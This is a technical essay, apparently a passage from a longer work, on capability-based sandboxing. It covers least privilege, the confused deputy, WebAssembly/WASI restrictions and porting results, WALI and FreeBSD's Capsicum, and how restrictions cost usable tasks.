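# Capability sandboxes and the cost of restriction, from WebAssembly to the action languages of AI agents

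## Authority, capabilities and what it means for a language to be expressive

A sandbox runs a program while keeping most of the computer out of its reach. Web browsers use one to run the code that comes with each page, and cloud companies use one to run programs from customers they know nothing about. In a capability sandbox, the program starts with no access to anything outside itself. The host, which is the program running it, then grants specific rights, such as permission to read one file or write to one folder. The idea comes from operating-system research of the 1960s. Developers now also apply it to AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses the actions, by making the agent act through a small restricted language. Withholding any right or language feature prevents some harm, but it may also prevent some work that somebody wanted done, and how much work it prevents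 is much less obvious.

A program that converts pictures from one format to another needs only the right to read one picture and the right to write one new file. A conventional desktop operating system instead lets it do whatever the person who started it could do. The converter can read that person's tax returns, delete the photo archive and, on most machines, send copies of both over the network. Even if the converter was written in good faith, a bug in the code that decodes pictures may let an attacker take it over with a specially made picture and gain the same access.

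Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro (2005) made the same point in *The Structure of Authority* about Solitaire, which needs to draw in its window, receive clicks and save a score to one file. Users at the time could run such a game in two ways. As an ordinary application, it could delete any file the user could delete. As an applet, a small program that ran in near-total isolation, it was harmless but could not offer to save the score.

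### Authority and least privilege

The authority of a piece of code is everything it can cause to happen outside itself, directly or through other programs. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) distinguishes this from permission, which covers only what a program may do to the things it can access directly. Suppose program A is allowed to read the password file and program B is not, but A sends B copies of the text. B then has authority to read the file without having permission, and authority is what matters to someone who has taken over B. An accurate list of permissions can therefore understate what a program can do.

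Much of the authority on an ordinary computer is ambient, meaning that a program has it only because of who runs it. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) gives the example of the Unix function that opens a file. The program supplies a file name but no credentials, and it never selects which of its rights to use. The request succeeds or fails depending on the account the program runs under.

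The standard remedy for excess authority is the principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They recommended this mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to audit when somebody suspects misuse. The privileges must still be enough to complete the job, so a converter that cannot write its output has less than the least privilege.

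Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended starting from no access and adding permissions, rather than starting from full access and listing exceptions. They argued that a mistake in a system that adds permissions tends to refuse something legitimate, which people notice quickly, while a mistake in a system that lists exceptions tends to allow something it should refuse, which may go unnoticed for a long time. This is a good argument, but a sandbox built on their advice will err mostly by blocking legitimate work.

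How much privilege the converter needs depends on how the user tells it which picture to convert. Miller and Shapiro compared two Unix commands that copy a file. With the first, `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the user's command shell passes two names to the copying program, which must open the files itself. Since the user might type any names, the program needs the right to read and write every file the user can. With the second, `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens the two files and passes the open files to the program, which needs no other access. Both commands produce the same result, but the least authority of the first program is the user's entire file system, and removing any of that access would break the command for somebody.

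An open file of this kind comes close to being a capability, which is an unforgeable reference that names a resource and permits its use. The word does not refer here to what an AI model can do. *Early Capability Architectures* traces the term to 1966, when Dennis and Van Horn of MIT used it in describing a hypothetical supervisor program for a computer shared by many computations.

### The confused deputy

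The best-known argument for capabilities comes from an incident in the late 1970s. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes it as a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code, in a directory named SYSX. Users who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. Later the staff had the compiler collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to a file named STAT in the same directory, so they gave it a licence to write files in SYSX. The company's billing records were also in SYSX, in a file named BILL. When a user named BILL as the file for debugging output, the compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had a licence for that directory. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

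It is hard to say which line of code was at fault. The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until the staff added the licence. Hardy considered the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse names in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse names in SYSX, but some users might have legitimate access to that directory. It could refuse the name BILL, but BILL was not the only sensitive file there, and somebody would have to revise the compiler whenever another appeared. Changing the operating system's rules did not work either. Each new clause that allowed programs to open files created holes in programs that had been secure, and each new restriction "broke other legitimate programs". When Hardy last wrote the rule down, it had fourteen logical operators.

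Hardy argued that the compiler acted on authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the staff who licensed it, and could not specify which one it was relying on for a given write. He therefore called it a confused deputy. The engineers tried adding a system call that let a program switch between its two authorities. This handled the billing file, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and things other than files also needed protection.

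Capabilities remove the fault by combining a file's name with the right to use it. The staff give the compiler a capability for STAT, and a user who wants debugging output passes it a capability for the output file. A user who has no right to write to BILL has no capability for it, and so cannot pass one. The compiler never handles a file name, and the operating system does not need to work out for whom the compiler is writing. Hardy added that his team had feared such a system would fill its storage with capabilities, but that the system usually turned out smaller than an equivalent conventional one. He gave no figures and was an architect at a company that made a capability system, so this is best read as a practitioner's report.

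Capabilities do not stop every confused deputy attack, though this went unproved for decades. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016), Rajani, Garg and Rezk built a small programming language and gave what they believed to be the first formal definition of freedom from such attacks. They proved that capabilities stop attacks in which the attacker chooses where the deputy writes, as at Tymshare, but not those in which the deputy already holds the right reference and the attacker influences what it writes there, as when a web server copies hostile text into a database. Capabilities can stop these too if trusted code never holds a reference to anything an attacker might want to change but cannot change directly. However, trusted code usually exists to change such things, and Rajani and colleagues conceded that these restrictions make the language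 useless for almost all practical purposes. Tracking where every value came from, including influence through the program's branches, prevents the attacks in their language without those restrictions.

### How rights move, and how to narrow them

A capability system is only as secure as its rules on who can obtain a reference. In the object-capability model, which most such systems follow, the basic unit is an object, which consists of running code and the references it holds. In *The Structure of Authority*, Miller and colleagues listed four ways one object can get a reference to another. The examples here use the picture converter.

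- Initial conditions. Some references exist when the system starts. The desktop program, for instance, begins with a reference to the user's files.
- Parenthood. An object that creates another holds the only reference to it at first. If the converter creates a scratch area in memory, nothing else can reach that area until the converter passes the reference on.
- Endowment. An object that creates another can supply it with references from among its own. The desktop starts the converter and gives it one picture to read and one file to write.
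- Introduction. An object that holds references to two others can send one of them to the other in a message. Halfway through a job, the desktop might pass the running converter a reference to a colour profile.

Because an object can acquire a reference only in these four ways, two groups of objects that no chain of references connects can never become connected. An auditor can therefore set an upper limit on what a program can reach by following references outward from it. The limit holds only if the language has no features that bypass these rules. Miller and Shapiro pointed out that C++ does because a program can turn an ordinary number into a pointer, and that Java and Smalltalk do because any object can communicate through certain global variables. A language designer who wants the guarantee has to remove those features.

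A plain capability gives complete and permanent access to whatever it designates, which is often too much. Its holder can grant narrower access by passing on a reference to an intermediary object instead. Suppose the desktop can read and write a picture file, but the converter should only read it. The desktop creates an intermediary that holds the file reference, answers read requests and ignores write requests, and gives the converter a reference only to that intermediary. The converter cannot reach the file directly. Other intermediaries can let through only certain messages or work only for a limited time.

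The same technique makes access revocable. In a pattern that Miller and Shapiro credit to Redell in 1974, the desktop creates two objects that share a variable holding the reference to the file. The first object forwards every message to whatever the variable designates, and the second can empty the variable. The desktop gives the forwarder to the converter and keeps the second object. When the desktop empties the variable, the forwarder stops working for the converter and for any plug-in the converter passed it to. (This assumes that the file object does not hand out direct references to itself.) Nobody can take back the capability itself, since the converter still holds its reference to the forwarder, but the desktop can revoke the converter's authority to use the file. Several researchers had claimed that capability systems cannot revoke access at all, which is true only if access means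 permission rather than authority.

### Computing and acting

The restrictions so far have concerned what a program can do to the world. That is separate from what it can compute, though people often use "expressive" for both.

In Miller and Shapiro's model, a program can have any number it can compute without needing permission, which would include somebody's private encryption key if it could compute that. But it can change something outside the computer only by sending a message to an output device it can reach. They compared a confined program to a pocket calculator from an untrustworthy manufacturer, which a customer can safely use for financial secrets because no wires lead out of it. Such a program may be able to compute anything that any computer can and still be unable to save a file. Conversely, a language with no loops and one command that deletes folders can compute very little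 but do a great deal of harm.

WebAssembly, a portable instruction format that browsers and servers run in a sandbox, mainly limits how programs can act on the outside world. They can compute freely, but they can affect things outside the sandbox only through imports, which are functions or resources that the host must supply. Designers who restrict computation itself usually do so to make programs easier to check. In a general-purpose language, it is undecidable whether a program will ever do some forbidden thing, meaning that no checking procedure can answer correctly for every program.

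Miller and Shapiro preferred to ask whether a system is a good one to build on. They thought it a poor question to ask what is possible in a system at all, since any system capable of universal computation can solve every solvable problem whose only input is data. A more direct way to compare restricted languages is to list the intended tasks and count how many can be done in each language.

Two counts are useful. Coverage is the share of intended tasks for which at least one permitted program exists, a permitted program being one that the host will run, with the rights it has granted, to the end of the task:

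coverage = (intended tasks with at least one permitted program) ÷ (all intended tasks)

Utility is the share that somebody actually completes in a test:

utility = (intended tasks completed) ÷ (all intended tasks)

If the restrictions hold during the test, utility cannot exceed coverage, because an author cannot complete a task that no permitted program can perform. Utility means little without a baseline, the share of the same tasks that the same author completes without the restrictions, because the author may fail some tasks even without the sandbox. Utility could exceed the baseline if a small language is easier to write correctly.

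A task can be lost in four ways, and checking for them in a fixed order assigns each lost task exactly one cause.

If no program in the language can do a task even when the host grants every right and switches off every check, the language cannot express the computation that the task requires.

The next step is to reduce the rights to those the host grants. If no program can then do the task, the task fails for lack of a right. The Solitaire applet that could not save a score is an example. Miller and colleagues argued that such losses are largely avoidable, because least authority by definition includes enough authority for the job. But no one drawing up a fixed list of rights before the program starts can anticipate what the job will need. The researchers' solution was to grant rights through the user's own actions. Polaris, a prototype from HP Labs, ran Excel in an account with almost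 no authority, and when the user double-clicked a spreadsheet, Polaris granted access to that one file. This shows that the approach can work for an existing program. However, the paper does not report how many tasks failed under it, and it describes the email client as the worst case among ordinary programs, because even the least authority it needs is a dangerous combination.

If the checks are switched back on and reject every program that would do the task, including harmless ones, the cause is false rejection. Rajani and colleagues give a very small example. Their formal capability system halts a program that copies a reference it has no right to write through, even if it never uses the copy. A system that checks each write as it happens lets the same program finish, and nothing protected changes.

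If a task fails even though a permitted program could complete it, the programmer did not find that program. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that people make errors when they must translate what they have in mind into a radically different language. They were writing about users who set protections, but the point surely also applies to programmers who must work within them.

### Ten tasks

Suppose the maker of the picture converter lets users write add-ons in a small language. Each add-on is a single formula, which the converter evaluates once for each pixel of the new picture. The formula can do arithmetic, make comparisons, use the width and height of both pictures, and look up pixels of the original at positions it computes. It has no loops and keeps nothing in memory from one pixel to the next. The add-on holds two capabilities, one to read the original and one to write the new picture.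 Since division by zero would crash the converter, a checker rejects any formula that divides by anything except a written-out number such as 9.

One author attempts ten tasks. In an ordinary programming language, with the user's full authority, this author completes all ten.

| Task | Result | Cause of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the picture grey | Done | |
| Invert the colours | Done | |
| Brighten by a fixed amount | Done | |
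| Mirror left to right | Done | |
| Soften by averaging each pixel with its neighbours | Done | |
| Fill an enclosed shape with colour, starting from one point | Lost | Computation cannot be written |
| Stamp on a logo from another file | Lost | Right is missing |
| Post the result to a web gallery | Lost | Right is missing |
| Stretch the picture to any width the user picks | Lost | Harmless program rejected |
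| Draw a shaded background, from dark on the left to light on the right | Lost | Author did not find the permitted program |

Utility is five out of ten, compared with a baseline of ten. Coverage is six out of ten because a permitted program exists for the shaded background.

Filling a shape fails because a pixel belongs to the shape only if some path connects it to the starting point. That path can pass through any number of pixels, but a formula without loops can read only a fixed number. Adding loops to the language would fix this but would also allow add-ons that never finish. The logo and the gallery need only further rights. A read-only capability for one logo file carries very little risk. General network access would let an add-on send the user's picture anywhere, so a careful host would instead supply an intermediary that can post only to the gallery.

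The same rule blocks division in both of the last two tasks, but only the second can be done without it. To stretch the picture, the formula must divide by the new width to find the right pixel of the original. The division is harmless because the new width is never zero, but the checker rejects it, and no formula that avoids it works for every width. To draw the shaded background, the author also divides by the width, and the checker rejects that too, but this division can be avoided. The shade is a whole number from 0 to 255, so the formula can compare 255 times the pixel's horizontal position with 1 times the width, 2 times the width, and so on up to 255 times the width, and count how many of these it reaches. The checker accepts this formula, though it is long and ugly.

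The converter's log records both failures as a refused division, so counting refusals would give two false rejections and a coverage of five out of ten. Getting the correct figure requires searching for a permitted program that the author missed, and failing to find one does not prove that none exists.

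## How WebAssembly and Capsicum confine programs, and which programs they shut out

The picture converter's lost tasks were easy to count because its ten tasks came from a made-up list. Real sandboxes have no such list, and the nearest substitute is a porting experiment, in which researchers try to run existing programs under the restrictions. Useful porting experiments exist for two capability sandboxes, WebAssembly and Capsicum. WebAssembly starts a program with no access and adds rights, while Capsicum, an extension of the FreeBSD operating system, lets an ordinary program open whatever it needs and then give up the rest of its access.

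### A module and its imports

A WebAssembly program is a module, a file of low-level instructions compiled from C, Rust or another language. No real processor uses these instructions, so the host translates them into those of the machine it is running on. Every function in the module declares the number and types of the values it takes and returns. Before running the module, the host checks that its instructions fit these declarations and rejects it if they don't.

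The module keeps its data in an array of bytes called linear memory. *Empowering WebAssembly with Thin Kernel Interfaces* (Ramesh, Titzer and colleagues, 2025) explains that the module declares how many 64-kilobyte pages it needs at the start and the most it may have, and that the host keeps every read and write within the bounds of the array. A bad pointer can corrupt the module's own data but not the host's. The module's instructions and the record of which function called which lie outside the array, so an attacker who overruns a buffer cannot plant new instructions or change where a function returns. A function pointer is a position in a table, and when the module calls through it, the host checks that the function there has the type the caller expects.

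WebAssembly has no instruction for making system calls, the requests to the operating system's kernel that ordinary programs use to read files and open connections. A module that needs to do anything outside its own memory must list the necessary functions as imports, each with a name and a type. The host supplies them when it starts the module, and if one is missing the module does not start. *AWS Serverless Infrastructure from WebAssembly Components* (2026), which describes cloud applications built this way, calls imported functions "capabilities". The term fits because a module cannot construct a reference to a host function that it was not given.

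*WebAssembly System Interface (WASI)*, a manual page for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, includes a complete module that prints "hello world". The module has one page of memory and one import, a function named `fd_write`. It first stores the text's position in memory, 8, and its length, 12, at the start of the memory. Then it calls `fd_write` with four numbers: 1 for the output to write to, 0 for the position of the two stored numbers, 1 for the number of pieces of text, and 20 for the position where the host should record how many bytes it wrote. The host reads the text from the module's memory and prints it.

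The list of imports limits the kinds of thing the module can do, and anyone can read it before running the module. The list does not show what `fd_write` can write to, which depends on the files and outputs the host has opened for the module. The module refers to these only by number.

### Handles, directories and worlds

If every host invented its own imports, a module written for one would not run on another. Mozilla's *Standardizing WASI* (2019) announced an effort to agree on a common set, the WebAssembly System Interface (WASI), and named portability and security as its two principles. Each of these aims led the designers to leave things out.

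A WASI program uses handles, which are references to resources that are already open. It has no general right to open files by name. Instead, the host opens ("preopens") certain directories when it starts the program and passes it a handle for each. The program can then open files inside those directories. According to the documentation for Wasmtime, a widely used WebAssembly host, this suits file systems because directories are hierarchical, so one handle can cover everything inside a directory.

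How the host grants rights depends on the WASI version, as WASI.dev's *Security* explains. In WASI 0.1, a module imports a general set of functions and can use them only on the handles it received at the start. WASI 0.2, released in January 2024, introduced components, WebAssembly programs with a typed description of their whole interface. Files, networking, clocks and random numbers are now separate imports, and the host chooses which to supply at link time, when it connects imports to real functions. A component with no network import cannot open a connection, and an auditor can see that by reading the component file.

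A world is a named set of imports and exports for one kind of program. WASI.dev's *WASI 0.3* describes several. The world for command-line programs includes files, environment variables, clocks and sockets. The world for web services leaves out files. A service in that world provides a function that answers requests, and it can also make requests.

WASI 0.3, released on 11 June 2026, also simplified networking. Under 0.2, a component had to pass a network handle into each call that opened a connection or looked up an address. Under 0.3, the host grants network access once, to the whole component. This weakens confinement little in practice, though it looks like a step back towards ambient authority. Code inside one component shares a memory and can use any handle the component holds, so a careless library compiled into it already had the same rights as the rest. To give the library fewer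 rights, a developer has to make it a separate component.

### One folder and no network

Suppose the picture converter is now a WASI program. The host preopens the folder where the user keeps photographs as `/pictures`, with permission to read and write, and supplies no network access. *WASI-tutorial.md* demonstrates the same set-up with a small program that copies a file. That program fails at first because it has no directory to open files in, and works after the user adds an option naming the directories it needs.

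To open `/pictures/cat.png`, the converter calls the usual `open` function from the C library, a set of standard functions that nearly every C program uses. The library compares the name with the preopened directories and finds that `/pictures` is, say, number 3. It then calls the host's import with 3 and the remaining name, `cat.png`, and the host looks for the file in that directory. If the converter tries to open a tax return in another folder, the library finds no matching directory and reports an error. An attacker who has taken over the converter can skip the library and call the import directly, but the call still needs a directory number, and the host has to refuse any name that leads out of that directory.

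The converter can:

- read, change, create and delete anything in the pictures folder and its subfolders;
- compute whatever fits in its memory, and run indefinitely unless the host sets a time limit;
- print messages, if the host has connected its standard output;
- influence other programs that use the folder. If a backup service uploads everything in it, the converter has the authority to send data to that service, although it has no permission to use the network.

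It cannot:

- open a file anywhere else, however it spells the name;
- open a network connection or look up an internet address;
- start another program or interrupt one that is running;
- read environment variables that the host has not passed to it.

This is much less than the user's full authority, but it is still more than the converter needs, and a bug could erase every photograph. Wasmtime lets the user mark each preopened directory as read-only, which prevents the program from creating, changing or deleting anything in it. If the originals are in a read-only folder and the results go to a writable one, the converter can do the same work, and a bug can damage only the results.

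The host must enforce these limits, so the same module with the same imports may be confined on one host and not on another. Node.js, for example, offers the same options for preopened directories, but its documentation warns that programs can escape them and advises against relying on its version of WASI to run untrusted code.

### Seventeen codebases

Ramesh and colleagues wanted to run existing Linux software as WebAssembly on factory equipment, cars and small connected devices. They recorded which of three interfaces could support each of 17 codebases, mostly popular Linux applications and libraries. The first interface was WASI, and the second was WASIX, a superset of WASI 0.1 whose developers added threads, signals and fuller socket support without waiting for the standard. Ramesh and colleagues built the third, WALI, which gives a module about 150 of Linux's system calls as imports.

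Of the 17 codebases, WASI supported one, WASIX supported four and WALI supported all. The researchers named a missing feature for each codebase that WASI could not support, and the table groups the codebases by that feature.

| What WASI lacked | Codebases | Supported by WASIX |
|---|---|---|
| Signals and control of other processes | bash (command shell), make (build tool), libncurses (terminal library) | bash |
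| Memory mapping | memcached (data cache), vim (text editor), sqlite (database) | None |
| Users and file permissions | openssh (remote login), virgil (compiler) | None |
| Operations on open files, sockets and devices | lua (interpreter), paho-mqtt (messaging), libevent (event library), openssl (encryption), libuvwasi (WASI library) | lua, paho-mqtt |
| Other system features | wasm-inst (command-line tool), wizard (WebAssembly engine), Linux Test Project | None |
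| Nothing | zlib (compression library) | zlib |

A signal is a notice that interrupts a running program, such as the one Ctrl-C sends. Memory mapping makes a file's contents appear as part of a program's memory, so the program can read the file without requesting each piece. The only program not shut out is a compression library, which does little except turn some bytes into others.

The one-in-seventeen figure measures how many of the sampled programs, written for Linux, would work without changes, and a single missing function was enough for a failure. This is narrower than coverage, which is whether any permitted program could do the task. Someone could write a text editor that never maps a file into memory, for example. The sample also leans towards hard cases. The Linux Test Project exists to test Linux itself, and libuvwasi implements WASI, so it needs another interface underneath it.

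Other ports show that a little work on the source can get much more software running on WASI. Python's *PEP 816* lists WASI 0.1 as the version that Python 3.11 to 3.14 run on, although Python is larger and more complicated than most of the codebases in the table. Go's *syscall wasip1*, part of the code that lets Go programs run on WASI 0.1, substitutes fixed values for some of what WASI lacks. It gives every program the process number 3 and the user number 1. If a program sends itself a signal, it ends, because WASI has no signal handlers. This doesn't affect software that only logs its process number, but a shell that must pass signals to the programs it has started cannot work this way.

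Chromium's *wassh libc sup* takes a different approach with an SSH client, a program for logging in to remote computers. Its developers found WASI fairly complete for their purposes and added what was missing, some in the C library and some as extra host functions. Their client therefore needs a host that supplies those functions, which gives up some of the portability that WASI was meant to provide.

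With WALI, all 17 codebases compiled, and nearly all ran correctly without changes to their source. The exceptions, including bash, sometimes call a function through a pointer of the wrong type. The C standard leaves the effect of such a call undefined. It often works on ordinary processors, but WebAssembly's type check stops it. The module format therefore prevents some behaviour even when the host grants every right.

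### Security, portability and unfinished work

The reasons that WASI's designers gave suggest that security does not explain the restrictions in the table. Their early note *Why not a more traditional set of POSIX-like syscalls?* sets out many of these reasons. POSIX is the standard that most Unix-like systems follow.

For security, WASI does not let programs open files by name from anywhere in the file system. Security also motivated smaller design choices, such as having separate functions for deleting a file and deleting a directory. The designers wanted each import to do one thing, so that a reader of the import list could tell what the module might do. They acknowledged that a host could also sandbox traditional file functions by filtering names. But different hosts would filter in different ways, and the designers thought capabilities would make it easier to restrict programs consistently.

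WASI's designers left out memory mapping mostly for reasons of portability. Its behaviour differs even among POSIX systems, some uses of it trigger signals, and most WebAssembly hosts cannot easily release a page from the middle of linear memory. The designers said they might add it later, and the C library for WASI already imitates it for programs that only read and write files in a simple way. They left out `dup`, which gives an open file a second number and which the Lua interpreter needs, mainly because programs use it to prepare for starting other processes. Support for sockets was unfinished. Sockets do not sit inside a hierarchy as files do, so the designers had yet to work out what a capability for one should look like.

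WASI's designers left out user accounts because many hosts have no users. A capability system also has a second reason to avoid accounts, since they are the source of ambient authority on an ordinary computer. Anderson's *A comparison of Unix sandboxing techniques* describes how the OpenSSH server splits itself into a trusted process with full system rights and less trusted processes that switch to accounts with few rights. Without accounts, WASI lacks the mechanism that OpenSSH uses to limit its own authority.

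Starting processes caused the longest argument. The traditional Unix method, `fork`, copies the running program, and the copy usually then replaces itself with another program. WebAssembly hosts can run many modules inside one operating-system process, and the designers did not want to lose that ability. In 2024 Sander, in *Process model?*, a discussion among WASI's developers, asked for a way to run build tools and compilers that depend on `fork`. Dan Gohman, one of WASI's designers, called `fork` "more of a whole-system design philosophy than a function". If a program might copy itself at any moment, every resource it can hold, including those from other components, needs a rule for what happens when the program is copied. Sander replied that only old programs would use `fork` and that they would not use the newer kinds of resource. Gohman conceded that a separate mode for old POSIX programs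 was probably possible, but he did not want to build two ecosystems with limited effort.

Another participant in that discussion supported processes but opposed `fork`. Instead, a program would name the new program to start and receive a handle for controlling it. This design would fit a capability system well, and Capsicum already has something similar, so process control is compatible with least privilege. WASI lacks it because the familiar version is hard to fit into WebAssembly and nobody has yet standardised a replacement.

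Ramesh and colleagues attribute none of the 16 failures to preopened directories. These directories provide most of the protection for the user's files, and the C library hides them well enough that many programs need no change. The features that the failed programs needed were mostly missing for reasons other than confinement, so at least for WASI, those failures are a poor measure of how much confinement itself limits programs.

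WASI 0.3 has closed a few of the gaps. Ramesh and colleagues had named four widely used features that WASI lacked: memory mapping, processes, signals, and asynchronous input and output, which lets a program do other work while it waits for data. WASI 0.3 adds the last of these. Under 0.2, each component ran its own waiting loop and could not coordinate with the others. The host now runs one loop for all of them, according to *WASI 0.3*, the announcement from the Bytecode Alliance, the organisation behind Wasmtime. Programs that wait for data in the older Unix style will still need a compatibility layer. A command-line program can also now end with a numerical code instead of only reporting success or failure, a minor change that matters to scripts.

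Support for threads, which let one program do several things at once, remains unfinished. Rust's *wasm32-wasip3* noted on 3 September 2026 that trying to start a thread returns an error. Its developers expected to have cooperative threads, which take turns at agreed points, before the end of the year. WASI.dev's *Releases* puts the proposal for native threads in phase 1, the earliest formal stage, and lists no proposals for signals, processes, memory mapping or users. The three codebases that needed memory mapping therefore still lack it. The messaging program that lacked a socket option may now have it, since WASI has had a full networking interface since version 0.2.

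### Exposing the kernel

WALI lets WebAssembly run the excluded programs by exposing Linux's existing system calls instead of defining a new interface. Linux has roughly 500 system calls, but the applications that Ramesh and colleagues measured used only about 140 to 150 between them, and many used fewer than 100. WALI implements the 137 most common ones in about 2,000 lines of C. For most calls, the host translates the module's memory addresses into real ones, checks that they are in bounds, and passes the call to Linux.

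Memory mapping and signals were harder to support, but they are evidently compatible with WebAssembly's memory protection. When a module maps a file into memory, the host places the file inside the module's linear memory. When a signal arrives, the host records it and runs the module's response at the next safe point, which in this version is the start of each pass through a loop. The host also blocks a few calls that would undermine the sandbox, such as those that would let a module reach the host's memory through the file system. As a result, a module under WALI still cannot corrupt the host or execute injected instructions. WALI usually takes less than 1% of running time, although the WebAssembly engine itself made programs nearly twice as slow as native ones.

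When bash runs under WALI and opens a file by name, Linux decides whether to allow it based on the account that runs the host, so bash again has ambient authority. A malicious module could delete the user's photo archive without leaving its linear memory. Its import list would show that it can open and delete files, but a harmless shell's list would show the same.

Ramesh and colleagues accept this and say that hosts should not expose WALI directly to untrusted software in the cloud. They intend it as a bottom layer, with a separate module above it that decides what each application may do. To show that this works, they compiled libuvwasi without changes, ran it on WALI and found that it passed all its tests. An application could then run on top of libuvwasi and get WASI's preopened directories. This arrangement also improves security, because a typical WASI implementation puts thousands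 of lines of code inside the host, where a bug could compromise everything, while a bug in a separate module can damage only that module's memory.

But an application above that layer is again limited to WASI, with the same gaps. The study shows 17 codebases running with the full Linux interface and, separately, a working layer that confines programs to chosen directories, but it does not show the 17 running while confined. Doing both would require a layer that offers nearly all the Linux calls and limits each of them correctly.

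Earlier attempts to confine programs on ordinary Unix systems went badly, as Anderson recounts. From the late 1990s, several tools intercepted system calls and compared their arguments with a policy, such as a list of file names that a program could open. But a file name only tells the kernel how to find a file, and another program can change which file it leads to between the tool's check and the kernel's lookup. Modern system-call filters cannot check file names reliably either, and their policies can easily forbid one call while allowing another that does the same thing.

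### Capsicum's capability mode

*Capsicum* (Watson, Anderson and colleagues, 2010) describes a design that avoids filtering and aims to bring capabilities to FreeBSD without replacing its Unix interface. A program starts with all of its user's authority and opens the files and connections it will need. It then makes the `cap_enter` system call, which puts it into capability mode. Neither the program nor any process it creates can leave this mode.

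In capability mode, a program cannot reach anything new through global namespaces, the naming systems that all programs on a computer share. These include file paths, process numbers, network addresses and the names of shared memory areas. The program can still use the files and connections it has open, and it can open files inside a directory it already has open, as long as the path contains no step up to a parent directory. FreeBSD enforces this during the lookup itself, so there is no gap between the check and the use.

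The ban on upward steps also blocks some harmless paths, such as one that goes into a subfolder and back out. Watson and colleagues considered more permissive rules but feared that programs working together could rearrange folders during a lookup and escape, so they chose the simplest rule "at some cost to flexibility".

An open file on Unix carries more rights than most programmers expect. A program that opened a file only for reading may still be able to change its permissions. Capsicum can therefore wrap an open file in a capability that lists the allowed operations, chosen from about 60. A program can make a narrower capability from a broader one but never the reverse. Capsicum also provides a version of `fork` that returns an open-file handle for controlling the new process, because the ordinary `fork` depends on global process numbers.

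Unlike WASI, Capsicum lets unmodified programs run as before, with all their old authority. The sandbox protects only the programs that developers have done the work of converting.

### What the ports required

Watson and colleagues converted several programs to use Capsicum. The simplest was tcpdump, which records network traffic and prints it as text. Attackers had repeatedly found flaws in the code that interprets this traffic. But tcpdump opens everything it needs at the start and then only reads and prints, so the basic change took two lines just before the main loop. A few more lines stopped it from reading the user's keystrokes.

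In capability mode, tcpdump could no longer translate network addresses into names. The C library does this translation, but it reads its settings file only when a program first needs a name, and by then tcpdump could not open the file. This dependency was not visible in tcpdump's main loop. The researchers blamed a common habit in layered software, where each component delays its setup until it is first used. They fixed the problem by sending the queries to a separate local service.

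The compression tool gzip took more work, because it opens files and processes risky data in the same program. Watson and colleagues split it into two processes. One opens the input and output and passes them to the other, which runs in capability mode and does the compression. This added 409 lines, about 16% of the program's size, most of them for passing messages between the processes. The sandboxed version at first ran faster than the original, because the user's chosen compression level never reached the second process, which then used the wrong algorithm. The compiler gave no warning because the variable existed in both processes. After the correction, the sandbox added about 2.4 milliseconds each time gzip started, regardless of file size.

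Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, had 4.3 million lines of code but needed only about 100 lines to use Capsicum, because its developers had already divided it into processes and written the code that passes files and messages between them. The effort evidently depends far more on how a program is organised than on how large it is. Anderson later cited bhyve, a program that runs virtual machines, which needed fewer than a dozen lines.

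Because Chromium ran on several systems, Watson and colleagues could compare six ways of sandboxing the same program.

| Sandbox for Chromium | Lines | Weakness noted by Watson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Windows access control lists | 22,350 | Leaves network connections and many USB sticks exposed |
| Linux seccomp | 11,301 | Default policy allows reading any file |
| Linux chroot | 605 | Needs full system rights to set up and leaves the network open |
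| Mac OS X Seatbelt | 560 | Grants broad rights |
| Linux SELinux | 200 | Grants broad rights, such as reading every file in a main settings directory |
| FreeBSD Capsicum | 100 | Leaves no separate policy for tools to analyse |

These figures come from Capsicum's designers and date from 2010, and several of the sandboxes have changed since. The counts also depend on what they include. For example, in 2017 Anderson described the SELinux policy from the same comparison as thousands of lines long. The six sandboxes also protect against different things, so a low count can come with weaker protection.

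In its original form, seccomp let a Linux program do little more than read and write files it already had open and then exit. This confinement is very strong, but a browser cannot work under it, so Chromium's developers ran a trusted helper alongside the confined code to make system calls on its behalf. This took thousands of lines of code, more than a thousand of them in hand-written assembly language. The helper's policy then allowed the confined code to read any file, which left weaker protection than Capsicum gives, even though Capsicum's rule is looser than seccomp's original one. Most of the code in Chromium's Windows sandbox also served to forward calls that the sandbox refused.

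Watson and colleagues called programmability the largest single problem with Capsicum and similar designs. Once a developer divides a program into processes that exchange messages, it becomes harder to write, debug and maintain, and no simple test shows whether the developer divided it in the right place. Counting added lines leaves out most of this difficulty. The compression bug in gzip, for instance, would have confused somebody for a day but taken perhaps one line to fix.

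### Programs written for the sandbox

All of these experiments began with software whose programmers had assumed full access. Someone who designs a program for the sandbox from the start can open files early, keep risky code separate and avoid depending on `fork`. Some of the difficulties found in a porting experiment therefore come from the original programmers' habits rather than from the sandbox itself.

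Programs written for the web-service world in WASI 0.3 may fare differently. A service that receives a request, consults two other services and returns an answer has no obvious use for signals, user accounts or memory mapping. The 17 codebases included no such service. *AWS Serverless Infrastructure from WebAssembly Components* describes applications built from components from the start. The obstacle it reports is that the major cloud providers don't support WebAssembly directly, which made it necessary to build a custom layer.

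WASI offers too much for some hosts. *Beyond Source Compatibility* (2026) has WebAssembly modules import ARINC 653, a specialised operating-system interface for aircraft software. It keeps WASI's C library for conveniences such as formatting text, but advises applications to avoid WASI's operating-system functions because they go beyond what the aircraft standard covers. Although WASI could support only one of 17 Linux codebases, it is too permissive here because the intended tasks are much narrower.

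Software written for a sandbox is also a biased sample, because people choose platforms that suit their programs. They write web services for WASI, but somebody who wants a command shell will choose another platform, and no record will list the shell as a lost task. Purpose-built programs therefore tend to make a sandbox look less restrictive than it is, while ports tend to make it look more restrictive. A better estimate would require a list of tasks drawn up before anyone chose a platform, and programmers who attempt each task with and without the sandbox.

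## What can be proved about restricted languages and safe checks

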